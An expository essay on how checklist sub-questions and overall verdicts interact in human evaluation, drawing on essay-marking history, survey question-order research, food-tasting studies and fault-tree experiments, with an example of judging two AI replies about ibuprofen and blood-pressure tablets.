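# Sub-questions and overall verdicts in human evaluation: when a checklist guides a judgement and when it takes its place

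## Overall questions, sub-questions and the ways of combining them

Schools, funding agencies and AI companies often need a judgement on work that can't be marked against an answer key, such as an essay, a grant proposal or a chatbot's reply to a patient. They can ask judges an overall question, which calls for one judgement of the whole thing or a preference between two things ("Which reply is better?"). They can also ask sub-questions, each about a single feature, such as whether the facts are right or whether the wording is clear. A checklist is the full set of sub-questions that a judge faces, whether the judge answers yes or no or picks a point on a scale. (Teachers and AI researchers usually call it a "rubric".) The overall verdict is the judge's own answer to the overall question. Many evaluations collect both checklist answers and an overall verdict, which makes it hard to tell whether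 the judge used the checklist to help form the verdict or just repeated the checklist answers in it.

Evaluators ask an overall question because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, recognises this in its rules for grant applications. Under its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most research project applications due since January 2025, reviewers score the importance of the research and its rigor and feasibility, each from 1 to 9, and mark the team's expertise and resources as sufficient or not. They also give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a lasting influence on its field. Adding up the other scores could not produce this one, since expertise gets no number, and the rules state that an application need not be strong in every category to do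 well. A project that uses only familiar methods may still be of critical importance. NIH currently averages the overall scores of all voting reviewers, but Cobb (2026), in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*, reports that in August 2026 the agency asked for comments on changing how it reports the results.

Legal work raises the same difficulty. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *JudgmentBench* that when the elements of quality are hard to list in advance, a simple preference between two documents may better preserve what experienced lawyers know, including their sense of persuasive force and strategic judgement.

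Unlike a verdict such as "This one is better", sub-questions show a developer what to fix and give an auditor something to check. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests of AI systems, records which criteria an answer passed and failed, how much each one counted and where the judges disagreed. Checklists also hold every judge to the same dimensions, which Yang and colleagues count among their strengths, though they add that judges may miss whatever the checklist's writer did not foresee.

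### Holistic and analytic scoring

Examiners were arguing over this choice in the 1930s. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, define holistic scoring as giving a whole essay one mark on a scale, with a final score that draws on at least two independent readers. In analytic scoring, a reader marks each criterion on its own scale.

The first large trial took place in Britain in about 1934. Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark 75 school essays out of a hundred by general impression. The same teachers then marked another 75 on a weighted scheme, with separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The weighted scheme produced more lenient marks with a narrower spread. The teachers never marked the same essays both ways, so the comparison assumes the two sets were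 equally good. Cyril Burt, who wrote the statistical part of the study, saw that a general impression also comes from distinguishable elements, which readers may value very differently.

A few years later the chief examiner for Devon, R. K. Robertson, put impression marking into real use. Four teachers quickly read each of about 2,500 entrance-examination essays, and Robertson averaged their marks. His successor, Stephen Wiseman, defended the system in 1949. He reported that when he marked essays analytically, the obvious best essay was often not at the top of the list. People have repeated this observation in various forms ever since, but it is one examiner's experience and assumes that his impression was right and the list wrong. Wiseman still thought analytic marking was better for teaching. In 1939, B. M. D. Cast had compared the methods of twelve teachers on forty essays and found analytic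 marking slightly better than general impression at telling candidates apart.

The early American evidence is no clearer. In 1950, Ann Coward of the Educational Testing Service compared "wholistic" with "atomistic" marking. She required the holistic readers to spread their marks over a ten-point scale with a peak near the middle, but gave the atomistic readers no such rule. Haswell and Elliot suspect that this instruction partly explains the correlations she found between the two methods.

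The testers worried most about disagreement between readers. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had a large group of judges grade the same student papers, and traced more than half of the variability in grades to random error or to individual readers' idiosyncratic preferences. Two remedies were published in 1966. Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman kept the quick overall impression but pooled five readers per essay, which averaged out the disagreement and made the scores reliable. Paul Diederich, writing for classroom teachers, tried to prevent disagreement by fixing what readers looked at, with a scale on which they marked separate traits and added up the marks.

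### Four arrangements

Suppose that a person who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Two AI systems reply, and a panel of judges has to decide which reply is better. The evaluator has also written twelve yes/no sub-questions for the judges to answer about each reply:

- Are its statements accurate?
- Does it mention that the two drugs can interact?
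- Does it avoid advice that could harm this person?
- Does it explain when to see a doctor?
- Does it give a dose limit?
- Does it suggest an alternative?
- Does it admit what is uncertain?
- Does it name a source?
- Is the wording plain?
- Is the order clear?
- Is the length suitable?
- Is the tone courteous?

The example is close to real practice. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) had physicians rate single answers on twelve questions and, separately, compare pairs of answers on nine axes.

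The simplest arrangement is the **overall question alone**, where judges read both replies and choose one. The instructions can still include a list of criteria. The annotators for *Empathy-R1* (2025), an AI system for mental health support, ranked responses by overall quality after being told to consider fluency, recognition of the person's problem, comfort and practical suggestions. By design, they did not score these criteria separately, so they had seen the list without committing to an answer on any item.

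In **verdict-first order**, judges answer the overall question before the sub-questions. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a task of this form. Nine eye doctors compared an AI system's write-up of a case with a human colleague's, without knowing which was which. They indicated which they preferred, then scored both on five criteria of diagnosis and management. In this order, a judge's answers to the sub-questions cannot influence the verdict on the same case. But each doctor rated about 33 cases, so from the second case on they knew the criteria and could consider them when choosing which write-up they preferred.

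Reviewers may also present their judgements in a different order from the one in which they made them. According to NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the assigned reviewers at a panel meeting announce their preliminary overall scores before explaining them factor by factor. But they arrive with written critiques, so they have already considered the factors in private.

In **parts-first order**, the judge answers the sub-questions before giving a verdict. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training AI systems to answer medical questions, uses this order with an AI model as the judge. The model compares two responses on each criterion and then names an overall winner. Under its instructions, the winner need not be ahead on every criterion. The model may count a clear medical error outside the listed criteria against a response, but it may not use an uncertain point outside them to break a tie.

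The last arrangement is **sub-questions alone**. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, with no overall question. OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose maker also sent out the survey, came first on all five, so ranking it first requires no rule for combining them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on accuracy, where each lost about 2% more of its comparisons than it won. On clinical utility, Gemini won 3.5 points more than it lost, while Claude lost 13.7 points more than it won. Which of the two is better overall depends on how much utility counts, which the physicians were not asked.

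Evaluators who want a single number at this point compute a composite score, which follows from the sub-question answers by a fixed rule. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

C = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w12·x12

Here xj is 1 if the judge answered yes to sub-question j and 0 if no, and wj is the weight of that sub-question. AsymmetryZero adds a threshold, and an answer passes if its total reaches it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that any such sum assumes the criteria contribute independently and linearly, so a combination of failings can't lower the total by more than the sum of what each failing would take off on its own.

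The weights can determine which reply wins. Suppose reply A in the ibuprofen example mentions the interaction and gives safe advice, but has no source, no dose limit, a muddled order and a curt tone. It earns eight yeses. Reply B fails only the questions about the interaction and about harm, so it earns ten. With equal weights, B wins 10 to 8. If those two questions count double, the replies tie at 10. If they count triple, A wins 12 to 10. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Better weights can fix cases like these, but they can't account for a feature that is missing from the list. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced Google's first medical question-answering model, acknowledges that its axes of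 evaluation were not exhaustive.

### Shaping and replacement

Let V0 be the overall verdict a judge gives without any sub-questions, V1 the overall verdict the judge gives with them, and x the judge's answers to all the sub-questions. In the ibuprofen example, V0 and V1 are each A or B.

A checklist shapes the verdict if V1 and V0 differ in distribution, meaning that the same population of judges, given the same pair of replies, would divide in different proportions with the checklist than without it. If 60 judges in 100 would choose reply A without the checklist and 75 in 100 choose it with the checklist, the checklist has shaped the verdict, for better or worse. The definition compares proportions because nobody can observe both verdicts cleanly in one person, since a judge who has worked through twelve sub-questions cannot unsee them. It therefore misses changes that cancel out. If ten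 judges move from A to B and ten others move from B to A, the proportions stay the same.

A checklist may affect an evaluation in three ways. It may draw judges' attention to the features it lists and away from everything else. Answering the sub-questions may change how much work judges put into justifying the overall verdict. The pooled result may also measure something other than the construct, the quality the evaluator set out to measure.

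Replacement comes in two forms. One is replacement by design, in which an evaluator reports C and uses no overall verdict, and anyone who reads the method can see this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) partly replaces the overall verdict in this way. Clinicians gave more than 26,000 preferences between AI systems' medical answers and also scored the answers on a checklist. One of the paper's rankings reverses a clinician's overall preference whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on either of two sub-questions, harmlessness or accuracy.

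Replacement in effect is harder to spot, because the overall question is still on the form and the judges still answer it. It means that V1 carries nothing beyond x. Once somebody knows a judge's sub-question answers, neither the replies themselves nor the judge's wider impression of them would help to predict the verdict:

P(V1 | x and everything else) = P(V1 | x)

The judge may not be computing C. A judge who counts the yeses is restating x, as is one who always lets the question about harm decide the verdict.

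Either effect can occur without the other. A checklist can shape a judgement without replacing it if, for example, a sub-question reminds a judge of the drug interaction and she then reconsiders the whole reply and changes her mind. If judges would have cared about the same twelve features in the same way without the checklist, their V1 could add nothing to x even though the checklist changed nothing.

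A high correlation between V1 and C is not enough to establish shaping or replacement. Suppose they favour the same reply in 90 pairs out of 100. If other judges saw the same pairs without the checklist, their V0 might also match C in 90 pairs, because replies that are better overall tend to be better on individual points too. A system that knows about the interaction is also more likely to know when the patient should see a doctor. In Feng and colleagues' results, OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions and GPT-5.5 came last on all five. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people compared AI models on four dimensions and named an overall winner, and the same model led all five rankings. Some of this agreement may come from the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answers to specific questions. The 90 matches are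 therefore not evidence of shaping unless the figure for V0 is known. They do not establish replacement either, because the other ten pairs may be the ones in which judges noticed something that the checklist left out.

It is just as easy to read too much into a low correlation with one sub-question. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner, so they usually reached a verdict without help from that dimension. Other sub-questions may still have helped, because participants declared a tie on communication style only 17 to 20% of the time. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data often preferred an answer they had not scored as safer. Length, clarity and completeness explained their preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, and the clinicians had rated clarity and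 completeness too.

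## How preceding questions change what the overall question is taken to ask

Judges may interpret "Which reply is better?" differently when it follows twelve sub-questions than when it comes first on the form. Survey researchers have worried about this kind of effect since the 1940s. Most of their evidence concerns happiness, where a question about life in general corresponds to the overall question, and questions about marriage, work or money to the sub-questions.

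By the mid-1980s the findings contradicted each other. Charles Turner reported in 1984 that married people rated their general happiness higher just after a question about their marriage than just after one about their finances. Most of them were happily married, and thinking about their marriage seemed to raise their general rating. This shift of the general answer towards the specific one is called assimilation. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had found the opposite in 1981, a shift away from the specific answer, which is called contrast. In their survey 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy" when the general question came first, but only 38.1% did when it followed the marriage question, even though more than 60% described their marriages as very happy.

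### Recall, then conversation

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The context paradox in attitude surveys*, tried to explain both results with a single account in two steps.

An earlier question first affects what people recall. Nobody can review a whole life in the few seconds that a survey question allows, so people use what comes to mind, which after a question about marriage is likely to include their marriage. If this were the only effect, asking a specific question first would always move the general answer towards the specific one.

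The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to be informative, which includes not repeating what they have just said. If a man is asked "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", he will probably talk about his children. If the first question had been about his work, his answer about the family would probably include his wife. The word "family" covers different people in the two conversations because of what he has already said. Strack and colleagues expected survey respondents to do the same whenever they took a question about their marriage and a more general question to belong together. Marriage would be fresh in their minds, but they would leave it out of the general answer because they had already covered it. If the questions seemed unrelated, they would have no reason to leave it out.

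In the test, 180 students at the University of Illinois answered two questions, one about their happiness with dating and one about their happiness with life in general. When the general question came first, the answers hardly correlated (r = .16). When the dating question came first, at the bottom of one page with the general question at the top of the next, the correlation was .55. A third group saw the questions in this second order, but first read an introduction saying that the researchers wanted to learn about two areas of life, dating and life in general. In that group the correlation was .26.

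Students might simply have ticked the same number for both questions, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time asking how many dates a month the students had and letting them give their own number. The pattern was even stronger, with correlations of –.12 when the general question came first, .66 when the dating question came first, and .15 with the joint introduction.

Question order barely changed the average happiness ratings in either experiment, although it seemed to lead people to base their answers on quite different things. Comparing only the averages would have missed this effect. A checklist could likewise change judges' reasons for choosing a reply without changing how many of them choose it.

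### One specific question or several

Evaluation forms usually have more than one sub-question. Schwarz, Strack and Mai varied the number of sub-questions in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (1991). They approached 456 German adults in the street and gave each person one of nine versions of a short questionnaire. Everyone rated their satisfaction with life as a whole and with their marriage or relationship. Some also rated their work and leisure time before the general question. The argument relies mostly on five of the versions. The intervals in the table assume that the versions were given to equal numbers of people, about 51 each.

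| Order of the questions | Correlation between relationship and life satisfaction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life question first | .32 | .05 to .55 |
| After the relationship question | .67 | .48 to .80 |
| After the relationship question, with a joint introduction | .18 | –.10 to .43 |
| After three specific questions | .46 | .21 to .65 |
| After three specific questions, with a joint introduction | .48 | .23 to .67 |

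With one specific question, the results match those of the dating study. The correlation doubled when the relationship was fresh in mind and fell sharply when an introduction tied the two questions together. Schwarz and colleagues' explanation is that people in the third row heard the life question as "Aside from that, how is your life?" The remaining four versions carried an explicit instruction either to include what respondents had already covered or to leave it aside. Among people told to leave their relationship aside, the correlation was about as weak as among those who had only read the introduction.

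The introduction made no difference when it followed three specific questions. The proposed reason is that people hear a general question at the end of a list as a request for a summary. Someone who has just rated their work, leisure and relationship, and is then asked about life as a whole, understands the question as "Taking these together, how is your life?" They therefore repeat information they have already given, rather than assuming that the researcher wants to hear about everything else.

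It may look odd that the correlation is lower after three questions (.46) than after one (.67), if people are summarising. But a summary of several things can't resemble each of them closely. Suppose k specific answers are unrelated to one another and equally spread out, and the general answer is exactly their sum. Each specific answer then correlates with the general one at

r = 1/√k

which is .58 for three questions and .29 for twelve. Real answers usually go together to some extent, which pushes the figures up. Still, an overall verdict that did nothing except add up twelve sub-questions could correlate quite weakly with any one of them. What matters is how well all the answers jointly predict the verdict.

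### What follows for a long checklist

If the judges of the ibuprofen replies are asked one sub-question, whether each reply mentions the drug interaction, and it shares a heading with the overall question, some will take the "aside from that" reading and compare the replies on everything except the interaction. This helps Reply B, which has a source and a dose limit but doesn't mention the interaction. An evaluator who added the sub-question to stress a danger would have removed that danger from these judges' verdicts.

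If this account is right, judges who see all twelve sub-questions on the form will treat "Which reply is better?" as a request to summarise the list. They could still give harm more weight than tone, because the phrase "taking these together" leaves the weighting open. But they would take the question to exclude anything that isn't on the list, such as a reply's failure to notice that the person seems frightened, and so might leave it out of their verdict even if they saw it. The checklist could then in effect replace the overall judgement even when judges are diligent and attentive.

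An Italian study, *Unpacking the Determinants of Life Satisfaction*, comes closest to testing a longer list. Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini gave 342 people, mostly economics students, one of three questionnaires. The first asked about life satisfaction without mentioning its parts. The second asked the same question after stating that research had shown family, friends, relationships, work or study, money and health to be important for life satisfaction. The third included the same statement and also asked people to rate their satisfaction with each of the six before the general question.

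Reading the list barely changed the average, which was 7.02 out of 10 without it and 7.08 with it, or the spread. Rating the six areas raised the average to 7.52 and cut the standard deviation from about 1.7 to 1.25. This is weak evidence that evaluators who only mention their criteria in the instructions, as Empathy-R1 did, disturb the overall verdict less than evaluators who require an answer on each. It is weak because a single sentence is easy to skip, and because the effect of the bare list was estimated so imprecisely that it could have been as large as the effect of the ratings.

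Angelini and colleagues also tested how well the six ratings together predicted the general answer. Of the people who had not rated the areas at first, 127 came back 20 days later, rated all six and then rated their lives again. The six ratings accounted for 17% of the variation in their original general answers and 59% of the variation in the new ones. The increase suggests that people were summarising the list, but the comparison overstates the effect of rating the areas first. The original general answers were given 20 days before the ratings, while the new ones came from the same sitting. Someone who was in a good mood or tended to choose high numbers that day would have given higher ratings throughout, so part of the increase would have appeared even if the general question had come first.

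The paper treats the closer fit as a gain in validity, on the view that people give a better-founded answer about their life as a whole after thinking about six important areas of it. That could be right, but people could also have stopped answering from their general sense of how life was going and reported on the six areas because the form had named them. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Even when the overall question followed the ratings, about two-fifths of the variation in answers remained unexplained, so if people were summarising their ratings, they weren't simply calculating an answer from them, though some of the unexplained variation is bound to be noise.

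Rating the areas of life first raised overall ratings by about 0.7 points more for people in poor health than for people in good health. Angelini and colleagues suggest that people in poor health think mainly of their illness when the overall question comes first, and that the list leads them to weigh it against the rest of their lives. That may well improve a judgement of a life, but it could distort a judgement in which a single flaw ought to be decisive. If a judge rates advice about medicines on twelve items, a dangerous omission may count as only one of them, even though the judge may have been right to dwell on it.

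### How well the account has held up

The conversational account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In the dating study, the drop in correlation from .55 to .26 had a p of .03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-tailed p is about .06. In the German study, the comparison that matters most for checklists is between the two groups with a joint introduction, whose correlations were .18 after one specific question and .48 after three. With about 51 people in each group, that difference is just significant at the .05 level on a one-tailed test but not on a two-tailed one. The study's full pattern is stronger evidence. The introduction lowered the correlation much more after one question than after three, and the two-tailed p for that contrast is about .02, but the contrast depends heavily on the remarkably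 high correlation of .67.

A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that the effects of earlier questions on life satisfaction were generally small and inconsistent across studies. Schimmack has since argued this further on the blog Replication Index. *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments* plots the same studies by size and finds that the smaller ones reported larger effects, a common sign that null results went unpublished. Correcting for this brings the estimated effect close to zero (p = .088), and the three results from Strack and Schwarz are far larger than the rest. Another post, *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, notes that the rise from .32 to .46 after three specific questions isn't statistically significant in samples of this size.

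Averaging may understate the evidence for a theory that predicts higher correlations in some layouts and lower ones in others, since the two could cancel out. Small studies can also show larger effects because their designers took more care to produce those effects. A direct repetition avoids both problems. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one from 2018 as "failed". More than 7,000 people answered the relationship question and the life question in one of two orders. The correlation was .38 with the relationship question first and .44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Many had already done other tasks in the same session, which might have obscured the effect, but among the 470 who met these questions first, the correlation was .41 in both orders.

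Schwarz and Strack offered the most likely explanation themselves, as a limit on their theory. A question can only bring to mind something the respondent wasn't already thinking about. People with a partner hardly need a survey to remind them of their relationship, so it counts towards their general answer whichever question comes first.

The replication did not include a joint introduction or a list of several specific questions, so it did not test the "taking these together" reading. It does weaken the support for that reading. If the correlation after one relationship question was really about .38 and not .67, the joint introduction had a much smaller correlation to reduce, and the difference between asking one question and asking three is no longer distinguishable from chance.

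Evidence from longer lists is mixed, and in two studies the list's effect depended on who was answering. In a telephone survey that Michael McClendon and David O'Brien published in 1988, a random half of the sample answered the general questions before questions on eight areas of life, and the other half answered them afterwards. McClendon and O'Brien used regression to estimate how much weight each area carried in the general answer, and found that the order changed the weights only for married respondents. If a list alone turned the general question into a request for a summary, the weights should have changed for unmarried respondents too. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues, in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the areas of life that were going best, particularly when they had rated the areas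 first.

### From one's own life to something on the page

People usually have some settled view of their own lives after living them for decades. A judge comparing two replies about ibuprofen has no settled view, and can reread both. It's hard to say in advance whether these differences make the overall answer more or less sensitive to the questions before it. The memory step should be weaker, because the judge has less to remember and can look again at whatever the sub-questions didn't bring up. The conversational step could well be stronger, because people know what they mean by a good life, whatever a survey seems to mean by it, but a paid judge is trying to work out what the evaluator means by a good reply, and the checklist is the best clue available.

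Surveys about public services are a little closer to human evaluation, since respondents judge something outside themselves. Van de Walle and Van Ryzin (2011), in *The order of questions in a survey on citizen satisfaction*, found strong effects of question order among ordinary citizens. Citizens may know little about the services they rate, so Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues, in *Question order bias revisited*, chose people who should be harder to sway. Their 458 respondents held grants from a Danish government agency and dealt with it regularly. Half rated the agency overall before rating its specific services, and half rated the services first. Even these experienced users gave higher overall ratings when the specific questions came first. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy than most in this field.

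Two older mail surveys, in Montana and Pennsylvania, found the same for questions about people's communities. According to *Question order effects on subjective measures of quality of life* (1995), respondents were more likely to answer the general question when it came after the specific ones, and more likely to answer it favourably. There was also some sign that the most recent specific questions had the most influence. If that holds for checklists, the twelve ibuprofen questions, which end on length and tone, would tilt the verdict towards those qualities and away from safety. An evaluator could easily guard against this by shuffling the order between judges.

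The Italian students, the Danish grant holders and the American residents all became more favourable after answering specific questions. When evaluators score replies one at a time, scores collected with a checklist may therefore not be comparable to scores collected without one. A preference between two replies is less vulnerable, because raising both equally doesn't change which one is preferred. The sub-questions would change the choice only if they raised one reply more than the other, as they might for a reply like B, which gets a yes on ten of the twelve.

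People judge a service or a town largely from memory. Evidence on how they judge an object in front of them comes from experiments in which people taste jam or chocolate with and without a list of qualities to rate.

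## What judges notice and overlook when they are given a list

Food companies test a product by asking consumers to taste it and say how much they like it. Earthy and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of question order on sensory perception and preference*, described a growing trend of also asking about the product's specific characteristics. The answers help a company understand why people like or dislike the product. But a question about salt may lead someone who wouldn't otherwise have thought about it to look for salt in the next cracker and like that cracker less.

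Something similar could happen to the judges of the ibuprofen replies. Because one checklist question is whether each reply names a source, they will look for one, and may hold its absence against Reply A more than they otherwise would. Judges busy with twelve sub-questions may also never think about whether a reply acknowledges that the person seems frightened. On the conversational account, they would notice whether it does but leave that out of their verdict. If they don't notice, telling them they can consider other things would do little good.

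### Tasting with and without a list

Tasting experiments test for shaping almost exactly as defined earlier. Researchers randomly split people into groups, give everyone the same products and ask only some groups the specific questions. These questions are often a check-all-that-apply list, on which tasters tick every word that fits the product.

Jaeger, Giacalone and colleagues (2013), in *Investigation of bias of hedonic scores when co-eliciting product attribute information*, ran nine studies of this bias, using beer, fresh fruit, tea, flavoured water, crackers and savoury dips. They compared tick-box lists with more demanding tasks, such as rating the intensity of each quality or saying whether it was "just about right". The tick-box lists had only a "weak and transient" effect on liking. This held whether people on average liked or disliked the samples, and whether they ate them or only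 smelled them.

A year later, the evidence that these lists are harmless looked stronger. Jaeger and Ares (2014), in *Lack of evidence that concurrent sensory product characterisation using CATA questions*, reported six more studies with over 700 consumers and found no effect on liking in any of them, even when tasters had to answer yes or no to every term, as the ibuprofen judges do. But most of the terms were positive, and Jaeger and Ares recommended studying lists with negative or neutral words more closely.

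*Risk of hedonic bias in sensory co-elicitations* (Jaeger, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reported less reassuring results from seven studies with 137 to 293 people in each. Five compared people who only rated how much they liked the samples with people who also ticked terms or rated how well each term applied. Liking differed between the groups in three of the five. In three studies, one of which evidently also made the first comparison, everyone had a tick-box list but the terms on it varied. Liking differed in two of those, and it fell when the terms drew attention to particular characteristics of individual samples.

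Chance is an unlikely explanation. With one test per study at the usual 5% level, three or more significant results out of five would occur by chance about once in 860 attempts, and two or more out of three about once in 140. Running more than one test per study would make such results more likely, though probably not enough to explain both.

Comparing different lists is more informative than comparing a list with no list. Tasters who answer extra questions do more work and may get bored or tired. When both groups tick boxes and only the words differ, boredom can't easily explain a difference in liking, so the content of the list must matter.

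In all seven studies, people rated their liking of each sample before they saw the terms for it, so the terms could not affect the first rating. By the second sample, tasters knew which qualities they would have to report, as the eye doctors did in verdict-first order, and could look for them while tasting. The studies probably underestimate how much a list can affect ratings, because the average includes first samples. If people taste five samples in a balanced order, a fifth of the ratings come from first samples, which lowers the average effect by a fifth. In parts-first order, the list could affect the first rating too.

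A list that makes people notice that one drink is watery can change their preferences, because they then like that drink less relative to the others. Jaeger, Jin and colleagues also thought that rating scales were more likely than tick boxes to change liking, because scales demand a more analytic approach. An evaluator who replaces yes/no sub-questions with five-point scales to get finer information may therefore disturb the overall verdict more.

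The studies that found no effect compared how much people liked the products, so tasters given a list could still have given the same ratings for different reasons, as the students in the dating study seemed to do.

Judges also pay uneven attention to the items within a list. *Check-all-that-apply questions* (Ares and Jaeger, 2013) found that a term's position affected how often people ticked it, and that this changed the conclusions about how samples differed. Randomizing the order of the terms reduces the problem, and in the 2014 studies rotating them had no detectable effect on liking.

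Whether a shift of attention counts as bias depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A food company wants to know how much shoppers will like a drink at home, where they have no list, so a defect that people notice only because of the list distorts the result. The person asking about ibuprofen has no list either, but the evaluator wants to know which advice is better, and that includes dangers this person wouldn't notice. A sub-question that makes judges notice a missing warning therefore improves their verdict, even though it shifts their attention in the way that worries food scientists.

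### Giving reasons and rating everything

The best-known evidence that analysis can make a judgement worse comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In one experiment, 49 college students gave their preferences among brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither.

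Wilson and Schooler gave the two results different explanations. People who analyse their reasons may settle on poor criteria and then choose by them. A student might like a jam for a flavour that is hard to describe, but write about its thickness because that is easy to put into words. People who evaluate every attribute make more moderate judgements, and the options start to look alike.

A checklist is much closer to the second task, since the evaluator supplies the criteria and judges don't have to invent any. A little arithmetic shows why the options might look alike. Suppose a judge scores several replies on k features and averages the scores. If the scores on each feature have a spread (standard deviation) of σ, and any two features have a correlation of ρ, the averages have a spread of

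σ × √((1 + (k – 1)ρ) / k)

With twelve features and a correlation of .3, the spread is about 0.6σ, so the replies look 40% closer together than they would on any single feature. The Italian students' life ratings were also closer together after they had rated six areas of their lives, although that spread was between people rather than between options.

Averaging scores for separate features can make the differences between replies smaller without making them less accurate. Errors in the separate scores partly cancel, so the average may be a better guide to quality than the score for any one feature. Averaging does harm when a few features account for most of the quality and the others dilute their effect, as when equal weights put Reply B ahead of Reply A.

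There are good reasons to doubt the standard that Wilson and Schooler used, since a student who likes a jam that experts rate poorly hasn't made a mistake. The jam experiment is therefore better evidence that analysis changes preferences than that it makes them worse. The standard suits courses better, because a student can be wrong about how well a course is taught.

A commenter on *Thinking Too Much*, a GreaterWrong forum thread about the research, raised another problem. If the experts had also judged without introspection, students who didn't introspect would agree with them more. The commenter expected this to be true of strawberry jam, though not of every field. The commenter was guessing about how the experts worked, but the same problem could easily arise in evaluations of AI. If doctors form their reference verdicts from a general impression, other doctors who use a checklist may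 look less accurate only because they worked differently.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that someone could see attitudes formed after reflection as better informed and less impulsive, although they did not hold this view themselves. They wrote that thinking about reasons is most likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about what they are judging, when their initial feelings and beliefs about it conflict, and when a reason that goes against their attitude happens to be prominent. A checklist can easily supply such a reason. If these conditions also apply to human evaluation, non-specialists judging medical replies will be easier to sway than doctors.

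The jam experiment is famous, but it compared only 49 students, so it is weak evidence for any general claim that analysis makes judgements worse. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, of New York University, have made a teaching video based on it, but a classroom demonstration is not an independent replication. The course experiment deserves more weight here because it is larger and included a task that resembles a checklist.

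### What an incomplete list hides

The students who evaluated the courses had every attribute in front of them. Evaluation checklists are rarely so complete, and their writers often add a final line for "anything else" to make up for this. An experiment about cars that won't start suggests that such a line helps little.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied the diagrams that engineers use to break a failure down into possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounts how college students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each cause accounted for. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named causes and a category called "All Other Problems". Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The instructions told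 both groups that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the three causes that the other group didn't see, and 7.8% to "other". If the other group had allowed properly for the missing causes, they would have put the combined 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14% there.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the three causes did not exist. It gives the full-diagram answers without those causes, scaled up to total 100%.

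| Cause | Full diagram | Shortened diagram | Full-diagram answers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | deleted |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | deleted |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | deleted |

The students' answers are very close to the last column. Many of them must have known that cars have ignition problems, but they answered almost as if these never happened. A third group, whose diagram left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine, did slightly better. They put 22.7% under "other", compared with 61.1% if they had fully allowed for the missing causes and 16.7% if they had ignored them. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures as a whole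 to be less likely.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, also took part. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but this seems a little harsh. With the same three causes missing as in the table, the mechanics put 21.5% under "other". They would have put 9.7% there if they had ignored the missing causes and 44.1% if they had fully allowed for them, so they went about a third of the way towards the right answer, compared with about 4% for the students in the table. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the advantage is uncertain, but one would expect it if specialists can think of more causes unprompted.

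Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people neglected causes missing from the diagram mainly because those causes didn't come to mind. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to made the neglect worse. They also tested whether people trusted the diagram to include anything important, by varying how credible its cover story was. Credibility explained none of the effect. This is evidence that a list can narrow attention even when people draw no conclusions from it about what the questioner wants. Checklist judges may also draw such conclusions, which would narrow their verdicts further.

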